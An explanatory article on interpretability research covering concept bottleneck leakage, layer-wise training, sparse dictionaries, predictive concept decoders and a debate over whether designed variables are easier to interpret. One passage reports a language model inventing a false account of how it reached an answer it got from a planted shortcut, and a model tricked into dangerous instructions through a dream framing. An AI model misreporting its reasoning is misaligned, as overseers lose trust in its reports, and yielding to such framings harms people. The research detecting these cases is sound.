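| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

If values above 0.5 count as "yes", the learned concept is always right. But it also determines y, because its value is 0.1 exactly when y = 0. Since y is 1 three-quarters of the time, H(y) is 0.811 bits. The true c₁ provides 0.311 bits of information about y and the learned one provides all 0.811, so the leakage is 1 − 0.311/0.811 = 0.62. The learned value also determines c₂ whenever c₁ = 0. If the model has learned c₂ exactly, the interconcept leakage is 0.5/√1.5 ≈ 0.41.

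Suppose the final part takes only this variable as input and answers 1 whenever the variable exceeds 0.25, which always gives the right answer. If a user replaces the variable's value with the true value of c₁, accuracy falls from 100% to 75%, because when c₁ = 0 and c₂ = 1, the variable changes from 0.4 to 0 and the answer becomes wrong.

Joint training can favour such a variable. Suppose nobody labelled c₂, so the bottleneck contains only c₁. Suppose also that each loss is the usual one for yes-or-no questions, −ln(probability given to the right answer). If the learned value were 0.1 whenever c₁ = 0, the final part could do no better than chance in those cases, and its average loss would be ½ × ln 2 ≈ 0.35. Raising the value to 0.4 for one of the two values of c₂ would let a flexible final part remove this loss. The concept loss would rise by ¼ × ln(0.9/0.6) ≈ 0.10, so the change would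 lower the total for any λ below about 3.4.

A larger λ doesn't necessarily prevent this. Raising the value only to 0.11 would reveal the answer just as completely and increase the concept loss by only 0.003. If the final part can learn to distinguish 0.10 from 0.11, this change would lower the total loss for any λ up to about 120.

Parisini and colleagues trained models on the same function with both concepts in the bottleneck. There was some leakage at λ = 1, and at λ = 0.01 the learned values of c₁ followed the answer more closely than they followed c₁.

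Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, had found similar behaviour on the knee x-rays. They trained models with a single concept in the bottleneck and compared them with a final part that received that concept's true value. For the tenth concept, the true value gave an error of 0.80, but the joint model's estimate gave 0.44, almost as low as the joint model's error of 0.42 with all ten concepts. The estimate must have carried a lot of information about the knee besides the concept.

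The sequential model's error for the same concept was 0.75, so its encoder added little. But the model did as well as or better than the true value for all ten concepts, even though its encoder was never trained on the task loss. An estimate between two grades may reveal how bad the knee looks overall, which a whole-number label can't do. Local training removes the encoder's incentive to add information about the answer, but its estimates can still contain some.

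### Same accuracy, different meaning

Parisini and colleagues looked for pairs of models that were equally accurate but differed in leakage. They measured each model's intervention loss, which is the accuracy of a final part trained on the true concepts minus the accuracy of the model's own final part when given those concepts. In the coin-toss example, the loss is 1.00 − 0.75 = 0.25.

| Data | Difference between the two models | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | Intervention loss |
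|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic tables of numbers | probabilities or raw scores | 0.993 and 0.995 | 0.990 and 0.991 | 0.000 and 0.301 |
| Flat shapes | λ = 5 or 0.5 | 0.993 and 0.992 | 0.965 and 0.965 | 0.000 and 0.139 |
| 3D shapes | λ = 0.1 or 0.01 | 1.000 and 1.000 | 1.000 and 1.000 | 0.000 and 0.674 |

The two models of 3D shapes show this most clearly. Checking every concept in both models would reveal no mistakes, but entering the true concept values leaves one model 67 percentage points less accurate than it should be. Concept accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a variable is exact, and even weaker evidence that the final part of the model uses the variable as the concept.

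Parisini and colleagues then tested four causes of leakage:

- Weak concept supervision. Leakage fell as λ rose, but levelled off above zero. Beyond a λ of about 10, the models often learned the task badly or leaked more.
- Variables with too much room. Models that passed on raw scores leaked more than models that passed on probabilities, and raising λ helped them less.
- Missing concepts. Removing a large share of the concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.
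- A final part that is too simple. When the answer depended on the concepts in a nonlinear way but the final part was linear, leakage rose in 7 of 9 comparisons, presumably because the encoder did some of the remaining work.

A raw score of 5 for "black wings" corresponds to a probability of 99.3%, and a score of 10 to 99.995%. For an example labelled as having black wings, the concept loss differs by less than 0.007 between the two scores, and weighting it by λ = 0.01 reduces the difference to less than 0.0001. An encoder can therefore use the range between 5 and 10 to carry other information while barely changing the concept loss.

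Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the usual design is at fault because its concept loss ensures that the concept can be recovered from its variable, but not that the variable contains nothing else. They add a penalty for differences between the variable and the value predicted from the concept. For a yes-or-no concept, this amounts to pulling the variable towards 3 for "yes" and −3 for "no", so scores of 5 and 10 would both be penalised. The lane detector's squared error already works like this, because it sets a target for the number itself.

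A simpler remedy is to train independently and pass on only 0 or 1 for each concept. Models trained this way had leakage scores close to zero. In models that did leak, the correlation between concepts-task leakage and intervention loss ranged across eight data sets from 0.49 on photographs of skin lesions to 0.84 on the 3D shapes.

However, a low leakage score doesn't show that a model uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports both scores for four designs, with one training run each. The ordinary bottleneck scored 0.052 for concepts-task leakage and the worst design scored 0.108. An energy-based design scored only 0.002, because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts. Its variables carried hardly any extra information, but that was little help in explaining its answers.

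### Right concepts from the wrong places

Even without leakage, a variable may represent something other than its label. Koh and colleagues used a majority vote to give all birds of a species the same attributes, so a crow is labelled black-winged even in a photograph that hides its wings. An encoder could predict that label correctly by recognising the species.

Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect an output, to see which parts of the image each attribute came from. For "wing pattern", the maps marked the whole bird, and for "leg colour" they did not mark the leg. This happened in both the independent and joint models, so the task loss can't be the cause. Margeloiu and colleagues warn that existing saliency methods may be poorly suited to these models, which is a good reason not to rely on any single map.

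Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, suspected that the data caused the problem. They made images of three playing cards. The concepts are the cards, and the answer is the poker hand they form, such as a flush or a pair. In two versions of the data, any of the 52 cards could appear, in many combinations. A third version used only 11 cards in six fixed hands, one for each possible answer.

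The encoders identified the cards more than 99.9% of the time in all three versions. In the two varied versions, typically 70–80% of the positive saliency was on the card that the concept named. In the version with fixed hands, the saliency maps for most concepts highlighted the wrong cards. The two and the four of hearts always appeared together in that version, so an encoder could confuse them without being marked wrong. The four of clubs appeared in two different hands, and its map did highlight the right card.

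A label thus rules out only alternatives that differ from it somewhere in the training data. If people measured the lane distances only on roads with a kerb, for example, the lane detector could learn to find the kerb instead of the lane markings. Adding images in which the kerb's position doesn't predict the position of the lane markings would solve this, but better labels alone wouldn't.

Labelled concepts can still make a model depend less on accidental cues. Koh and colleagues pasted each species of bird onto its own type of background, then changed the pairings for the test. The standard model got 63% of the birds wrong, and the bottleneck models got 48–50% wrong. Each species had appeared on only one type of background in training, but an attribute such as black wings had appeared on many because many species share it. The bottleneck models got about 7% of the attributes wrong, twice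 as many as on the ordinary photographs, so they may have learned something from the backgrounds too.

### When the list of concepts is incomplete

The birds were an unusually easy case in one respect, because the 112 attributes are enough to determine the species. If the list of attributes is incomplete, a strict bottleneck has to lose accuracy. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts in a local biopsy, such as the grade of the tumour. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of these concepts covers. If the model leaks that information into "tumour grade", a doctor who corrects the grade will also change the model's information about the spread.

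They advise testing the list first by training several kinds of final part on the true concepts. If even the most flexible one performs poorly and no more labels are available, they conclude that the task doesn't suit this approach.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that this would exclude most real tasks. It proposes allowing leakage but controlling where it goes. Its main example is a hybrid model of the bird task with only 22 labelled attributes. The final part of the model receives the 22 variables for these attributes and 500 unlabelled variables, which can carry whatever information the attributes leave out.

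He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Under sufficiency, the extra variables contain everything in the image that helps to identify the species and that the attributes don't supply. Under localisation, the information that an attribute contributes about the species is in the variable that a user would change, and not somewhere among the 500. To encourage this, he adds another loss:

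L_int = average of L_y(f(c, z), y)

where z stands for the unlabelled variables. It is the task loss after someone has replaced every estimated concept with the true one, so the model does badly in training if the final part can't make use of true concepts.

The hybrid model identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for an independent model with the same 22 attributes. It predicted the attributes almost as well, and entering their true values improved its answers. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared which five variables mattered most for identifying each species in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, compared with 4.5 for two independent models trained from different random starts. Without the extra loss, the overlap was 2.0.

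In a further test, he removed the concept loss. He picked 22 neurons in an ordinary network, assigned an attribute to each, and trained the network to answer correctly when the true attributes replaced the neurons' values. Interventions then worked. The neurons had also started to represent their attributes. A neuron's value was higher for a bird with its attribute than for one without it about 81% of the time, against 50% by chance. Training the rest of a model to treat a part as if it represented a fact can therefore make that part partly represent it.

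Espinosa Zarlenga objects to calling leaky models uninterpretable without a testable definition. He argues that when the list of concepts is incomplete, a strict model's answers are no better explained than a leaky one's, and far more of them are wrong. He grants that some leaky models stop responding to interventions when concepts are missing, and that leakage may do more damage when new data differ from the training data.

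His critics can fairly reply that a testable definition does exist, since one can measure whether a variable carries more information than its concept. They can also point out that the hybrid model is about 26 percentage points more accurate at identifying birds than the strict one because it uses information outside the labelled attributes, probably carried mostly by the 500 variables that nobody can read. Agreement about the five most important attributes is little evidence of what those other variables contribute. A user who sees "black wings" and "medium-sized" next to the answer might believe that these explain it.

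Interventions are also a weaker test than they seem. In a concept embedding model, a popular leaky design, each concept has one list of numbers for "present" and another for "absent". The model mixes the two according to its estimate of whether the concept is present, and a user who intervenes selects one of them. During training, random interventions always select the list for the true value. Parisini and colleagues point out that the model can therefore learn to put more information about the answer into that list. For a photograph of a crow, selecting "black wings" might then amount to entering "crow". They found this effect on the birds and on the synthetic tables, but not on three other data sets.

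Entering the correct concept values can raise accuracy even if the final part of the model does not use the concepts as people do. A fairer test would also enter false values, such as "red wings" for a bird without them, and check whether the model's answer changes to a similar bird that has red wings.

### Correcting some concepts but not others

Few users will check every concept, and correcting only some can have a different effect from correcting them all. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that a model can satisfy localisation exactly, and come arbitrarily close to sufficiency, while correcting its concepts does arbitrarily large harm.

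Correcting a wrong estimate of a concept can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Suppose the answer y equals the concept c, which is 0 or 1 equally often. The estimate ĉ is wrong 5% of the time, equally often for either value. An unlabelled variable z is 1 when ĉ is wrong and 0 when it is right, and the final part of the model flips ĉ when z = 1, so every answer is correct. If a user corrects a wrong estimate, z is still 1, so the final part flips the corrected value and the answer becomes wrong.

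This model meets both of Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions. The concept determines the answer, so z adds no information once the concept is known, and z alone carries no information about the answer. But every correction a user has reason to make turns a right answer into a wrong one. This is possible because the conditions cover only what information the variables carry, not how the final part uses it. The extra loss L_int penalises wrong answers after a correction, so it would discourage this particular model.

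L_int doesn't cover the intermediate steps, when a user has corrected only some of the concepts. Verghese and colleagues trained hybrid models on the birds with 80 different lists of 50 attributes, and corrected the attributes one by one in 512 random orders. With L_int, the loss was lower on average after all the corrections than before them, but in 91.2% of the orders it rose above its starting level at some point.

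The figure sounds worse than it is because it includes any increase in loss, however small. The largest increase during the corrections averaged 0.0054, whereas correcting all 50 attributes in models trained without L_int raised the loss by 0.0198. However, the researchers averaged the loss over many birds before comparing, so a correction could raise the loss for some birds without raising the average.

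One likely cause is that a partial correction creates combinations absent from the model's training data. If a model mistakes a crow for a brown bird and a user corrects only the wing colour, the final part receives a description of a brown bird with black wings. The unlabelled variables also keep the values the encoder first gave them. Verghese and colleagues found more harm when the list of attributes left out more of the information relevant to identifying the species.

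They propose yet another loss. In training, it picks a random set of concepts to correct, corrects one more, and penalises the model if this makes the task loss rise:

L_mono = average of max(0, loss after the extra correction − loss before it)

Used together with L_int, this loss reduced the average largest increase to 0.0004 and the share of orders with any harm to 51.4%. Accuracy stayed at about 78% throughout. The squared error of the attribute estimates was slightly higher than without either loss (0.146 compared with 0.141). So engineers can train directly for helpful corrections with little loss of performance, but this doesn't reveal what the unlabelled variables contain.

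### Concepts from language models

Because labels are expensive, language models are an attractive source of concepts. Commonly, a language model writes a list of concepts for the task, such as the visible features of each species. A vision-language model, which compares pictures with text, then scores how well each description fits an image, and a final part learns to predict the answer from the scores.

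These scores may never have been checked against the images. Furby and colleagues mention a system of this kind that assigned the concept "long tail with white stripes" to a bird whose tail was out of sight. Parisini and colleagues expect the scores to leak much as those of a sequential model do, because a vision-language model's representation of an image contains more than how well the image matches one description. They suggest testing the method on data whose concepts people have already labelled. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that models with automatically written concept lists still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, so the lists must be leaving something out.

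A bottleneck inside a language model would face this problem on a much larger scale, because the next word of a text can depend on almost anything, while a bird's species depends on a limited number of attributes. A strict bottleneck would need a list of everything that matters, so in practice the model would need unlabelled variables beside the labelled ones, as in the hybrid bird model. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that his case for leakage is strongest for large general-purpose models of this kind, and that insisting on removing leakage could make concept-based versions of them unappealing before anyone has explored what they can do.

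He also sees a similarity to sparse dictionaries. Researchers who use them hope to find directions that each respond to one concept, which is close to his condition of localisation. They also accept that the rest of the model contains much more. On this view, changing a language model's behaviour through one such direction is benign leakage. The order differs, though, because with a bottleneck people choose the names first and then train the variables to match.

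As of 2026, this extension to language models is mostly an argument by analogy. Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments and the main real-world tests by Verghese and colleagues use image classifiers. But the flipped-concept example applies to any model with unlabelled variables, so researchers would have to test a labelled variable in a language model as they would in a bird classifier, by intervening on it alone and together with others.

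## Local objectives without human labels

In a concept bottleneck, engineers apply a loss directly to one part of the model and choose the concept that part should represent. Either choice could explain why such parts are easier to interpret. Several other training methods give every layer its own loss, but nobody chooses what each layer should represent. Researchers developed these methods mainly to save memory, train layers in parallel or imitate the brain, so they have measured accuracy much more often than interpretability.

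### Training one layer at a time

Greedy layer-wise training attaches a small temporary classifier to each layer of a network. For a network that sorts photographs, the procedure is:

1. Pass a photograph through the layers as usual.
2. At each layer, have the small classifier predict what the photograph shows from that layer's activations alone.
3. Adjust the layer and its classifier to reduce the error, without passing any correction back to earlier layers.
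4. After training, throw away all the small classifiers except the last.

If layer k computes f_k from the previous layer's activations h_{k−1}, and its classifier is g_k, the loss is

L_k = average of ℓ(g_k(f_k(stop(h_{k−1}))), y)

where ℓ measures the error in a prediction, y is the right answer, and "stop" passes the numbers forward but blocks the slopes. People did label the photographs, but only with the final answer, and every layer gets the same label. Nobody tells the third layer to detect wheels.

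In the driving system, this would mean giving the lane detector its own small steering module and training the pair on the steering angle. The small module could compute the correct angle from 2l + r and l + r as easily as from l and r, so this local loss doesn't favour the distances l and r either.

Duan and Príncipe (2021) survey methods of this kind in *Training Deep Architectures Without End-to-End Backpropagation*. They find that nearly all the local objectives measure how well a layer separates the classes, for example by how far apart it places a cat and a lorry. They also claim that modular training makes deep learning more transparent. That is plausible for engineers who want to debug one module at a time, but they can test a module separately without knowing what its output represents.

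### What early layers throw away

Wang, Ni and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Locally Supervised Learning*, split a 32-layer image classifier into modules and trained each one greedily. The more modules there were, the worse the network did:

| Number of modules | Test error |
|---|---|
| 1 (end to end) | 7.37% |
| 2 | 10.30% |
| 4 | 16.07% |
| 8 | 21.19% |
| 16 | 24.59% |

Linear probes predicted the class more accurately from the first greedy modules than from the same layers of the end-to-end network, but accuracy hardly rose in later modules. To find out why, Wang and colleagues estimated how much information each layer kept by training one network to reconstruct the photograph from the layer's activations and another to classify it from them. In the end-to-end network, information about the photograph fell gradually from layer to layer, while information about the class stayed roughly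 constant. In the greedy networks, both dropped sharply within the first few modules.

A toy example in *End-to-End Training Induces Information Bottleneck through Layer-Role Differentiation* (Sakamoto and Sato, 2024) shows how a layer can lose information about the answer it is learning to predict. Points of one class lie on a circle of radius 3, mostly towards the right, and points of the other lie on a circle of radius 1, mostly towards the left. The distance from the centre separates the classes perfectly, but a linear classifier can't compute it and does best by using the horizontal position. The vertical position doesn't help the classifier, so a penalty on large weights shrinks the layer's weights for that coordinate to zero. The layer then maps (−0.5, 2.96) and (−0.5, 0.87), which belong to different circles, to the same value, −0.5. A later layer that could have computed the distance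 from both coordinates can no longer do so.

The same seems to happen in real networks. Sakamoto and Sato trained a 50-layer classifier greedily and got 89.9% accuracy, compared with 94.8% for end-to-end training. They then retrained the later layers end to end, starting where the probes had stopped improving. Accuracy rose only to 90.8%, so the earlier layers had probably discarded much of the information needed to close the gap.

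Layer-wise training therefore makes the final answer readable in earlier layers, but those layers discard some other facts, which no probe of later layers can recover.

Sakamoto and Sato also tracked how strongly each layer's activations depended on the photograph and on the class during training. In their larger networks, both kinds of dependence fell in the middle layers under end-to-end and layer-wise training. Under layer-wise training, both fell in the last layers too, but under end-to-end training the last layers stayed strongly dependent on the class and became only slightly less dependent on the photograph. Sakamoto and Sato conclude that end-to-end training gives layers different roles, whereas a shared local objective makes their roles uniform. They don't show that people would recognise these roles, but there are probably fewer intermediate facts to find if every layer is trained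 to do the same job.

One remedy is to reward layers for keeping information about the input. Wang and colleagues added an image reconstruction loss to each module's classification loss, and report accuracy comparable to end-to-end training with less than 40% of the memory. Sakamoto and Sato instead rewarded layers for dependence on the input image, and accuracy fell. They point out that a layer can keep all the information by copying its input, without learning anything. Even when such a reward works, it only ensures that the information is still present somewhere in the activations, as it is in the pixels.

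### Greedy InfoMax

A local objective can also do without labels altogether. In Greedy InfoMax, from Löwe, O'Connor and Veeling (2019), in *Putting An End to End-to-End*, each module learns to recognise which pieces of data belong together. For photographs, it works as follows:

1. Cut the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of overlapping patches.
2. Have the first module turn each patch into a list of numbers, z.
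3. Take one patch, and mix the list for a patch a few rows below it with lists for random patches.
4. Score every candidate z′ by exp(z′ᵀWz), where W is a learned matrix.
5. Adjust the module and W to reduce −log(score of the true patch / sum of all the scores).
6. Train the next module in the same way on the first module's output, again without passing corrections back.

Neighbouring patches often show the same object in the same light, so the objective rewards a module for representing whatever they share. A module that has learned nothing gives equal probability to the true neighbour and each of 16 random patches, so its loss is ln 17 ≈ 2.83.

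The invertible-matrix trick works on this objective too: multiplying every list by M and replacing W with (M⁻¹)ᵀWM⁻¹ leaves all the scores the same.

Löwe and colleagues provide the closest thing to a direct test of whether locality affects readability, because they compared Greedy InfoMax with a network trained end to end on essentially the same objective. They froze both networks and trained linear classifiers on the activations. These classifiers are probes for facts that played no part in the networks' training. For comparison, they also trained networks on the labels themselves:

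| Training | Objects in photographs | Speech sounds | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours, one module at a time | 81.9% | 62.5% | 99.4% |
| Neighbours, end to end | 80.5% | 64.9% | 99.6% |
| Labels, greedy | 65.2% | 73.4% | 98.7% |
| Labels, end to end | 71.4% | 77.7% | 98.9% |

Local training made little difference with the neighbour objective, and the gap on photographs was smaller than the variation between training runs. The prediction target mattered more, at least for objects and speech sounds, although the shortage of labelled photographs also hurt the networks trained on them. Probes for the speaker's identity gave similar results at each layer of the two neighbour-trained networks, so the similarity extends beyond the final output.

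There is much less evidence about single neurons. Löwe and colleagues show the patches that most excite selected neurons, and say that neurons in later modules seem to respond to increasingly meaningful features. They don't quantify this trend or show comparable patches for the end-to-end network. Few studies directly measure how interpretable locally trained networks are. Counting object detectors or intervening on single units would be more informative than another comparison of accuracy.

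### The Forward-Forward algorithm

Geoffrey Hinton's 2022 Forward-Forward algorithm gives every layer the same objective but is designed to keep the layers from repeating each other's work. The network receives an image with a right or wrong label. Each layer learns to produce a long activation vector when the label is right and a short one when it is wrong, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared activations. To classify a new image, one can try each label and choose the one that produces the longest vectors.

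A layer rescales its activations to length 1 before passing them on. Suppose a right label produces (3, 4), of length 5, and a wrong one produces (0.3, 0.4), of length 0.5. The next layer receives (0.6, 0.8) in both cases. Rescaling removes the difference in length, so the next layer can only separate right labels from wrong ones using the direction of the activations.

The training objective makes the length of each layer's activation vector indicate how well the label fits the image, but it assigns no meaning to the vector's direction. Rotating the vector doesn't change its length, so the objective doesn't determine what individual neurons represent.

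The algorithm also performed poorly when Sakamoto and Sato tested it. A small network recognised 96.4% of handwritten digits, but only 9.4% of colour photographs from ten classes, which is no better than guessing. Using an example image as the label, and supplying it again at each layer, raised accuracy on the photographs to 48.7%. Adding layers made the results worse, so forcing layers to do different things evidently doesn't ensure that they do useful things. The added layers probably made results worse because information about the image or the label was lost as it passed through the network.

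### Two ways to train a sparse dictionary

Researchers face the same choice when they train a tool to interpret a finished network. A sparse dictionary is usually trained on a local objective, ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where ĥ = Dz is its approximation of the activations h. The dictionary can lower this error by capturing whatever makes the activations vary, whether or not it affects the output. Suppose one direction varies by 10 but has no effect on later layers, while another varies by 1 and determines the next word. Leaving out the first adds 100 to the squared error and leaving out the second adds only 1, so a dictionary with room for one direction would keep the first.

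Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained dictionaries to preserve the output instead. They put ĥ in place of h, ran the rest of the frozen network, and reduced

KL(ŷ, y) + λ‖z‖₁

where y is the network's original prediction, ŷ is its prediction with the rebuilt activations, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much the two differ. A third version adds the average squared error in the activations of all later layers.

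They compared the three on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using dictionaries that damaged its predictions by similar amounts:

| Dictionary trained to preserve | Directions active at once | Directions in use overall | Increase in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

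The ordinary dictionary needed more than twice as many active directions as the output-trained one, so many of its directions must represent things that have little effect on the output.

The dictionary trained only on the output learned quite different directions when retrained from a different random start, and the activations in later layers were far from the originals. The frozen network could reach the same prediction through a different calculation, perhaps one it doesn't normally use. Someone who intervened on one of these directions would see the output change and could wrongly conclude that the network normally works that way. Adding the error in later layers to the training objective mostly solved this. The directions became similar between runs, and the later activations came about as close to the originals as with an ordinary dictionary, though training took 2 to 3.5 times as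 long as for an ordinary one.

To compare readability, Braun and colleagues had one language model describe each direction from five examples and another use the description to predict the direction's activations. The ordinary dictionary and the third version scored equally well when they had similar numbers of active directions. When the two dictionaries preserved the original model's predictions equally well, the third version scored higher at two of the three layers tested. This is encouraging, but the third version isn't purely end-to-end, since it also has targets inside the network.

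A later comparison favours the ordinary objective. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on a much larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with up to 144 million tokens. Dictionaries trained to preserve the model's output stopped becoming more readable at around 72 million tokens, and ordinary ones with 50 active directions overtook them. Huang and colleagues suggest that the output may be too easy to preserve, so the dictionary soon has little left to learn from. Their output-trained dictionaries lacked the extra loss on later layers used in Braun and colleagues' third version, so the result doesn't count against that version.

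### Explainers trained to predict behaviour

Huang and colleagues' main proposal, the predictive concept decoder, takes end-to-end training further. Its encoder and decoder are trained together to explain a frozen language model. For each token, the encoder reads the model's activations and keeps only the 16 most active of 32,768 directions. The decoder, a copy of the model with a small set of adjustable weights, receives only these directions from the model's activations.

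The first stage of training uses ordinary web text in three consecutive stretches of 16 tokens. The model reads the first two, the encoder compresses its activations on the second, and the decoder has to predict the third. The loss is

−Σ log p(next token | earlier tokens of the third stretch, encoder's output)

The researchers then freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions, such as what the model assumes about a user's job. The encoder never receives the question, so it has to pass on information that is useful for many questions. As in a concept bottleneck, all the information goes through a narrow layer, but here an automated pipeline names the directions after training.

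The decoder sometimes revealed information that the model's answers left out. In one test, the model was given a "top-secret shortcut" containing the answer to a question about prime numbers. When asked how it had found the answer, the model tended to invent a clever method, while the decoder often reported the shortcut. When the researchers tricked the model into giving dangerous instructions by presenting them as part of a dream, the decoder identified the trick half the time, compared with less than 30% for the other methods. On a more complicated trick, removing the 16-direction limit more than tripled the decoder's success rate, so the narrow layer had been blocking relevant information.

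People can check the decoder's answers against the active directions, but only if the directions' descriptions are accurate. In one example, the conversation implied that the user was male. The relevant directions were described as being about the names "Jeff" and "Luis", but neither name appeared in the conversation. The directions apparently carried information about men in general.

The names can also be too broad to provide strong evidence. The decoder attributed about half of the model's refusals of harmful requests to worries about legal liability. Huang and colleagues point out that a direction related to legal contexts was among the most active in 48 of 50 cases. But its description also covers full stops and references to future events, so it might be active on many harmless requests too.

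A case involving arithmetic has better support because the evidence includes an intervention. The model often ranks 9.11 above 9.9, and about 30% of the decoder's answers about such comparisons mentioned times and dates. Directions related to dates were among the most active more than 90% of the time. Meng and colleagues (2024) had already found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrected the error.

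The encoder that worked best for the decoder did not work best for people. Replacing that encoder with a frozen ordinary dictionary made the decoder much worse at answering questions about users. But when Huang and colleagues added a known concept to the model's activations, the ordinary dictionary had more directions whose descriptions matched the concept than the encoder did. They describe the decoder as a very rough stand-in for a human reader, because training makes the directions legible to the decoder, and people benefit only as far as they can read the same directions.

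## Parts designed by people

With a sparse dictionary, researchers find a direction in a trained model and then guess a name for it, whereas engineers decide what a part should stand for and then build it. Wentworth argues in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* that a part designed this way can still need interpreting.

### The argument from labels

His argument has two premises:

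1. A model's labels do no work in its computation.
2. Interpretability is about the link between a model's internal quantities and things in the world.

If both are true, interpreting a labelled model means ignoring the labels and working out what each variable corresponds to, as people have to do for a neuron. Wentworth concludes that a node named "tree" is no easier to check than a neuron that seems to respond to trees.

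A calculation with his sprinkler network illustrates the first premise. Suppose in a given season there is a 30% chance of rain and, independently, a 20% chance that the sprinkler is on, and either one makes the sidewalk wet. The chance of a wet sidewalk is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44, so someone who sees a wet sidewalk should put the chance of rain at 0.3/0.44 ≈ 0.68. If they then learn that the sprinkler was on, the chance of rain falls back to 0.3, because the sprinkler already explains the water. The program would compute the same probabilities if its variables had random names, such as "xq7" for "rain".

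The argument is older than deep learning. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott attacked "wishful mnemonics", names that describe what a programmer hopes code will do. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes his complaint that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is, until proven innocent, "merely begging the question". McDermott said the researcher should call the loop "G0034" instead and see whether he can still convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding.

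*Truly Part of You*, on Read the Sequences, gives another of McDermott's examples, a program that links a node named HAPPINESS to a node named STATE-OF-MIND. If STATE-OF-MIND is renamed G1073, the program no longer looks as if it knows anything about happiness. Ireson-Paine writes in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, a short review named after McDermott's paper, that McDermott spent three pages on the misuse of "is a" and admitted to making the mistakes he ridiculed.

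Mitchell adds that researchers name tests after the abilities they hope to measure. By 2021, programs had outscored people on a benchmark with "question answering" in its name, although they could do well on such tests by exploiting statistical shortcuts. Likewise, a hand-written lane detector might pass a "lane-detection" test without being able to detect lanes reliably.

McDermott's version of the argument is weaker than Wentworth's, and I think easier to defend. It still allows a programmer to show that a variable means something. Renaming the variable removes the suggestion of meaning that came from its name, but not any evidence that it has one.

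### What engineers supply besides names

The HAPPINESS node fails the renaming test because it has only a name. Most variables in working software also have a procedure that sets their values. In *All of Alex Khripin's Comments + Replies*, a LessWrong page that includes his exchange with Wentworth, Khripin imagines a hand-written tree detector that looks for green pixels. Anyone who reads its code can predict that it won't work in deciduous forests in autumn and winter. Khripin calls this detector interpretable but not robust. Wentworth replies that it isn't interpretable, because anyone who took it for a tree detector would be wrong.

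They seem to disagree mainly about which fact the part should stand for. The detector identifies green pixels exactly but trees only inexactly. A reader can see this from the written rule without running any tests. Learning the same about a neuron that responds to trees in summer would require testing it on many photographs.

Khripin also pointed out that in a model like the sprinkler network, the label "season" may come from a calendar and "sprinkler" from a sensor on the valve. Renaming "sprinkler" to "xq7" leaves the sensor attached to the valve, so anyone who traces the wire can recover the meaning. In this sense a designed part has its meaning before it has any values. Wentworth is right that the arithmetic doesn't depend on the label, but the label also records how people connected the variable to the world, and renaming removes that record without changing the connection.

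Wentworth answered this kind of objection by extending his claim to ordinary software. He said that variables in large hand-written programs also come to differ from what they supposedly represent, and that many common bugs are of this kind. But he granted that the problem is much worse in automatically generated systems of the same size. As another commenter replied, someone who grants this can hardly maintain that deep learning is no less interpretable than hand-written software, which nobody had claimed was perfectly interpretable.

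A different reply concerns the calculation that connects the parts. One commenter argued that it would be major progress to discover that a neural network was performing a known method of probabilistic inference on some large network of variables, even if researchers still didn't understand most of the variables. When people build a system as a probabilistic model, they know from the start which inference method it uses. Wentworth called this a decent argument and said he at least partly accepted it, but added that a neural network and a network of probabilistic variables are both circuits with much the same structure.

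The sprinkler network shows how much known structure can help a reader identify a model's parts. There are 120 ways to assign its five names to five unlabelled nodes. Only two fit the arrows, because the season must come first, rain and the sprinkler must both follow from it, and the wet sidewalk must come before the slipperiness. The reader can then use the probabilities to tell rain from the sprinkler, since sprinklers run more in summer. This works because the reader already knows the five names and how the things they refer to cause each other.

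Interpretability also depends on the number of parameters. In a comment on *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes supposes that a probabilistic program needs M unlabelled parameters for a problem and a deep network needs N. If M is 5 and N is 5,000, he says, the program is obviously easier to interpret and the post's title is wrong. He says that basically neither is interpretable if M is a trillion and N is a quadrillion. Another commenter doubts that M is often much smaller than N. They think a neat model with few parameters is possible when people understand the process very well, as in some physics experiments, or when the data are so noisy that there is little more to extract.

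Some structures are easy to follow in single cases but hard to understand as a whole. A researcher in program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs, objected to Wentworth's post by pointing to work that approximates neural networks with decision trees. A tree with 20 yes-or-no questions on each path can have over a million endpoints (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). Reading 20 questions is enough to see why the tree reached one decision, but hardly anyone could predict what it would do across all inputs. The researcher saw the ability to trace a decision as a victory over neural networks, and it is one for an investigator who has to explain a single bad decision.

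### When people can't write all the parts

All these advantages depend on people having designed the parts. Wentworth's best reply is that people cannot hand-code the whole structure for the problems that deep learning solves, so a fair competitor would also have to learn its structure. A learned probabilistic model with a billion nodes would have no labels, and tracing its connections wouldn't help much, because nobody would have chosen what most of the nodes were for.

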